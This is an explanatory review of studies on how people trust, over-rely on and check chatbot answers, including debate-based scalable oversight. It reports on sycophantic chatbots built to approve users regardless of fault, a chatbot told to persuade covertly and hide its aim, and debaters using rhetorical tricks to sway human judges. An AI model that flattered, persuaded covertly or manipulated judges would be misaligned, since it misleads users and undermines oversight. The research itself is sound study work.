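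Many participants didn't recognise the flattery and described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" and "fair". According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they did so about as often as people who had used the critical chatbot. In the second experiment, sycophancy had more influence on people who considered the adviser objective.

Some participants in that experiment were also told that a person had written the reply, and others that an AI had. People rated the same replies lower and trusted them less when they thought an AI had written them, but the replies influenced them just as strongly. Low reported trust in chatbots therefore doesn't show that people are resisting their advice.

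The experiments compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that found fault with the user, and included no neutral adviser, so the differences may partly reflect annoyance at criticism. Cheng and colleagues say that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. But the sycophantic chatbot had instructions to support them whatever they had done, so its approval was no evidence of whether they were right.

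*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) included an ordinary version of the model. On a five-point scale for respect, an objective persona averaged 3.66 and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. The ordinary model's ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the sycophantic personas. Either the ordinary model was already agreeable enough, or people were mainly reacting against the objective persona's manner. Either way, a company that follows its users' ratings has little reason to make a model more objective. User ratings also favoured the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

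The appeal of a sycophantic chatbot can last for weeks, though it seems modest. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people spent three weeks either discussing personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI or using no AI. People generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic AI than among those who used the neutral one. Feeling understood accounted for much of the difference, but greater certainty did not. People may therefore return to a flattering chatbot without believing its advice is more accurate.

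### Saving effort

People sometimes accept a chatbot's answer with little thought. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender" and study it with problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

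In the first of three experiments, 359 people each worked on seven problems, and 238 of them could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half the problems, and followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The second figure overstates the harm, because people often choose the tempting answer without help. Participants with no assistant solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with an assistant solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one, whether or not they consulted it. A wrong assistant therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Overall, people with the assistant solved about 51% of the problems, slightly more than people without it, even though it was wrong half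 the time.

People's confidence averaged 77.0% with the assistant and 65.3% without it, a larger increase than in their accuracy. They did not become significantly less confident when the assistant gave them more wrong answers.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found a similar pattern in five experiments with AI advice that was usually wrong. People who had access to the advice almost stopped saying that they didn't know, and gave more wrong answers with greater confidence. Without rewards for accuracy, they answered more questions than people who had no AI but got fewer right. The advice must therefore have replaced some right answers as well as some "I don't know" responses.

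If people follow wrong advice to save effort, they should do it less when accuracy pays. Shaw and Nave tested this with 450 people. Some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately after each problem whether they had solved it. The first two rows of the table cover only the problems on which people consulted the assistant:

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
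|---|---:|---:|
| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected right advice | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Solved the problem, assistant wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the problem, assistant right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the problem, no assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Rewards and feedback together made people better at telling right advice from wrong, raising d-prime from about 0.3 to 1.2. Greater suspicion alone would have made them reject more right advice too. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers. They also did much better than before without the assistant, so wrong advice now lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points instead of 12. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback, which showed people that the assistant made mistakes.

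*Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that people in earlier experiments over-relied less when checking was more worthwhile, which also supports an explanation based on effort. But when Shaw and Nave gave people only 30 seconds per problem, those people didn't consult the assistant more often than people with no time limit, and they didn't follow more of its wrong answers (72.3%, compared with 74.6%).

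Some people may have accepted wrong answers for reasons other than lack of effort. Shaw and Nave didn't directly observe how carefully people considered the advice. Someone who thought about the bat-and-ball problem, arrived at 10 cents, and saw the assistant agree would look the same in the data as someone who copied the answer without thinking.

### When people reject good advice

People also trust AI too little. *The Decision to Verify* cites research in which people hesitated to accept a model's predictions even though it was substantially more accurate than humans, and explanations didn't overcome their reluctance. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* rejected more than a quarter of the correct advice they received.

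People seem to judge a chatbot's answer partly by how plausible it looks, so the same person can accept a wrong answer and reject a right one. In Shaw and Nave's study, the wrong answers were the ones that came to mind most easily, and people accepted most of them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the right answer often looked unlikely, and people rejected about a third of the right answers that came without an explanation or sources.

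It also matters whether people asked for the advice. People who consult a chatbot already think it may help, so experiments that count only these cases miss the people who avoid it. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the assistant at most once, and these people generally trusted AI less. With no time limit, they solved 51.5% of the problems. People who used it more solved 80.0% when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, or about 50% overall, so those who avoided this assistant did no worse. If it had been right 95% of the time, the same rates would have given its users about 77%. Participants chose how much to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the comparison shows how distrust that is reasonable with a poor assistant can hurt people's results with a good one.

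As models improve, rejecting right answers may become the more common mistake. If people accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones at the rates seen in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, but the model was right 95% of the time, they would accept about 30 wrong answers and reject about 260 right ones out of every 1,000. The harm from each mistake would depend on the stakes. Rejecting a correct recipe may waste a few minutes, while accepting a wrong dose of medicine could cause serious harm.

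## What makes people better at catching misbehaviour?

A good remedy for overtrust makes people better at telling faulty answers from good ones. A remedy that only makes them more suspicious also leads them to reject more good answers, which isn't worthwhile when faults are rare.

### Warnings and lessons

A short lesson about chatbots can make people suspicious of right answers as well as wrong ones. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian school students eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Nineteen students first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only a general introduction.

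| | General introduction | Full text |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rejected wrong recommendations | 44% | 51% |
| Rejected right recommendations | 19% | 37% |

The first difference could easily be due to chance, but the second was statistically significant. D-prime was about 0.7 for the students who read the introduction and 0.4 for those who read the full text, though both figures are imprecise because there were so few students. At these rates, if a chatbot were right 95% of the time, readers of the full text would reject about 4 more wrong answers and 168 more right answers than readers of the introduction for every 1,000 answers the chatbot gave.

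Telling people to be sceptical didn't help in two experiments by the psychologists Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. Participants sorted geometric shapes, or judged whether images were real or AI-generated, using AI advice that got worse over time. According to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, published by their research project, TRR 318, the instruction hardly changed how people used the advice and tended to make their performance worse. People noticed the decline anyway and trusted the advice less, and their trust didn't fully recover when the advice improved again. But the warning in Nahar and colleagues' experiment raised detection without lowering the ratings of true answers.

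Practice may work better than reading. For *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop at a French middle school in which students practised judging a chatbot's replies and improving their prompts. Two days later, 76 students who had attended and 40 who had not attended worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

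The trained students used fewer of the poor prompts than the untrained students (51.5%, compared with 66.7%) and about as many of the good ones. Their average d-prime for telling the two apart was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for the untrained students, but this difference could be due to chance. The clearest change was that they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time after using a poor prompt, compared with 28% for the untrained students. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly made students more likely to act on a problem they had noticed. This would be useful, because people who notice a fault often do nothing about it. However, which classes attended depended on the school's timetable, so the groups may already have differed, and nobody tested whether the habits lasted.

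Training can also improve the answers people get. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank options in survival problems alone before consulting an AI assistant. After people received training in writing prompts, the assistant copied their mistaken rankings less often, but their mistakes still affected its advice.

### Revealing what the chatbot is for

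A disclosure can tell people which conversations deserve suspicion, whereas a general warning applies equally to every answer. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence, without revealing that aim. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

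| What participants were told | Participants | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 509 | 12.6 points |
| It is an AI | 494 | 13.1 points |
| It is an AI with instructions to change your opinion | 497 | 6.3 points |

The plain AI label made no meaningful difference, probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Among those who saw no label, 98% said so afterwards. The third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim. They argued against the chatbot more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

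They also seem to have discounted good information. An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's claims as accurate, with little difference between the groups, so the disclosure mostly made people more resistant to accurate claims. Some skepticism is reasonable, because a one-sided selection of true facts can mislead. But every participant talked to the same persuasive chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure helps people tell its good arguments from its bad ones. Their greater resistance could be entirely due to a change of criterion, meaning that they became less willing to accept any argument, good or bad.

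Such a notice would still produce that resistance in the right conversations if only persuasive chatbots carried it. But this depends on operators telling the truth, and an operator who wants to deceive people has good reason not to. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. The effect may also be smaller in other settings. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop study, labels and a warning reduced the chatbot's influence only slightly.

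### Help from a lie detector

Software can pick up clues that people miss, as the simple classifier did in the RogueAI game, but people then have to decide whether to believe it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave 373 people verdicts from a fictitious AI lie detector. Each participant read ten statements that other people had written about events such as an operation or a car accident. Half of the statements contained lies. A slider showed the detector's verdict (truth or lie) and its confidence level, and participants gave their own verdict on a matching slider. The researchers set the detector's verdicts to be right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others.

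They scored the results by the area under the curve (AUC), the same measure as the AUROC used for semantic entropy. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen true statement. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every cut-off on the slider, so becoming equally more suspicious of every statement doesn't change a person's AUC.

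| Detector's accuracy | AUC, detector alone | AUC, people using the detector |
|---|---:|---:|
| 89% | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 54% | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Under the standard assumptions, 0.90 corresponds to a d-prime of about 1.8 and 0.76 to about 1.0. Nobody judged the statements without a detector, but people with the poor detector did about as well as people usually do alone, so the good detector probably helped a lot. People would have done even better by copying its answers.

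People mostly overruled the detector when it labelled a statement a lie. Their verdicts were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the detector's on a 100-point scale, but only 5 points closer to "lie" when it labelled a statement true. The higher the detector's confidence that a statement was a lie, the further people moved from its verdict. This is partly because a verdict near the end of the scale leaves more room to disagree, but that can't be the whole explanation, since disagreement didn't grow with confidence when the detector labelled a statement true. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people resist accusations because they assume honesty by default and because calling someone a liar has social consequences. People who thought they were better than the detector also disagreed with it more.

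These lies were told by people, and users may be less reluctant to accuse a chatbot. Lies were also far more common here than faults are in most chats. If only 5% of statements were lies, and a detector correctly identified 89% of lies and 89% of truths, about 70% of the statements it flagged as lies would be true, so it would be sensible to doubt many of those flags.

### Judging an answer after seeing it

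*Confirmation bias* tested two aids for people who had to judge a model's answers on subjects they didn't know, such as medicine, law and the invented language Lojban. The model's accuracy was 75%, and participants knew that it was right most of the time.

In the first study, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 before choosing between two answers, and half of them first read arguments the model had written for both. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but their accuracy hadn't improved significantly more. However, they did better on the questions the model got wrong, with no clear loss on the rest. This is consistent with greater sensitivity, although the researchers hadn't planned the comparison. Neither group did better than the model alone.

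In the second study, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them got a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. The poor quality of the lists partly explains this result, since experts thought only about 40% of the points would be useful for a non-expert to check.

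The research also biased people towards the model's answer, making them more confident in it even when it was wrong. They may have treated support for any of the model's claims as support for its conclusion. For instance, a person might confirm that a legal rule exists and overlook that the model applied it wrongly. Offering some participants a $15 bonus for each right answer didn't prevent the bias.

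Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Reading the model's answer may therefore lower the scores of some good researchers and raise those of some poor ones, though ten people are too few to be sure.

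### Debates and critics

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that each model will expose the other's errors. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 68 people who judged factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Participants either watched and questioned two copies of GPT-4o in a debate, or consulted a single copy that argued for a randomly assigned answer.

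Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Debate mainly helped people keep right answers. When a single adviser argued against people who had been right, about half switched to the wrong answer. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of single-adviser sessions. The benefit of debate for sceptics was smaller and could be due to chance.

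The comparison gives debate an unfair advantage because the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a chatbot normally argues for the answer it rates most likely. In July 2025, *Confirmation bias* reported no known published test with human judges in which debate, or any similar method, had beaten a leading model that chose its own side.

Debate also lets models win by rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about which of two suspects had committed a crime in a detective story. In most debates, the researchers had one side use a trick, such as needless length, jargon, a logical fallacy, or repeated emphasis on an early piece of information. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The true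 effect may be smaller, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one model judge.

Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side that used a trick. These participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting a trick may protect people from it, but participants answered the question after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected an argument may be more likely to call it biased.

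Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so two of them may have been harder. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited other things, such as motive. Asking judges to look at the physical evidence first might help, but Liu and colleagues haven't tested this.

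A model can also act as a critic and point out flaws for a person to consider, but it may miss some. In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models compared pairs of research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. They often failed to pick the sound one, and their choices depended partly on which proposal they read first. Sometimes they preferred the flawed proposal because it was more specific or followed common practice. A person who relied on such a critic could become more confident in a bad proposal.

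Debate and critique belong to a field called scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise models that may be more capable than their supervisors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production.

### Feedback and expertise

The largest gain in sensitivity came from Shaw and Nave's experiment, where paying people for right answers and giving them immediate feedback together raised d-prime from about 0.3 to 1.2. Payment alone seems to do less. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong, in which payment raised people's accuracy from 9% to 16%. People without AI scored 27%. The tasks were different, but these results suggest that much of the gain in Shaw and Nave's experiment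 came from feedback.

Ordinary chats rarely give users feedback on whether they were right to trust an answer. Someone who accepts a wrong answer may never find out, and can stop checking after a run of answers that seem good. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that students who had good early experiences with an AI system examined its later recommendations less carefully. Users can get some feedback by regularly checking an answer they have no reason to doubt.

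Knowing the subject helps too. In the same study, students who knew more about programming were better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. The tutors followed wrong AI suggestions less often overall, but had no clear advantage when the AI gave only written reasoning. Wrong suggestions still led participants to make more mistakes than they made without AI.

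Knowing more about AI may make people overconfident. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. MIT Media Lab, discussing a study on spotting misinformation, warns that tools which mainly give quick answers may help in the short term but weaken people's own skills.

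### How to check a suspected change

A user who thinks a chatbot has changed can test that impression without special training. For example, someone who uses a chatbot to summarise reports may feel that it has started leaving out important figures.

1. Save the whole exchange, including earlier messages, the date, the model's name and any settings or custom instructions. All of these can affect a reply, and the chatbot may never produce the same one again. Liu and colleagues published all 68 of their debates because nobody could regenerate them exactly.

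2. Send the same prompt in several fresh conversations, with the same settings and with memory turned off. This shows whether the fault is common or was a single unlucky reply. In the first *Confirmation bias* study, people gave the right answer in 72 conversations about questions the model had originally got wrong. In 20 of those conversations, the model had simply supported the right answer this time. If the fault appears only in the original conversation, its length or content is a more likely cause than a new model. If the fault is a false statement, the user also needs to look up the truth, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

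3. Compare the new replies blind with an unchanged reference. The best reference is a set of ordinary replies to the same prompts, saved before the suspected change. Replies that someone kept because they were especially good will make any current model look worse. A frozen version offered to programmers is another option, but it may lack the app's system prompt, so a difference might come from the product rather than the model. Someone else should remove the dates and names and shuffle the order, because people tend to find what they expect and may favour whatever they read first. The reference also protects against rising standards, since a stricter reader will be stricter with both sets.

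4. Decide in advance how many pairs to judge and what counts as worse, then count every result. People who stop as soon as they have seen enough bad replies will find a decline too often. With 20 pairs and no real difference, the new reply would look worse in 15 or more only about 2% of the time, so a score of 15 is good evidence of a change. If the new replies really were worse in 80% of pairs, the user would reach 15 about four times in five. If they were worse in 60%, the user would get there only about one time in eight. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a small decline, which can take thousands of tasks to detect.

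5. Report an example that other people can reproduce, with the prompt, the settings, the dates, and how many runs showed the fault out of how many tried. Remove any private information first. Engineers can investigate a fault they can trigger themselves, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. The report should describe what changed and leave the cause open, since users have often been wrong about it.
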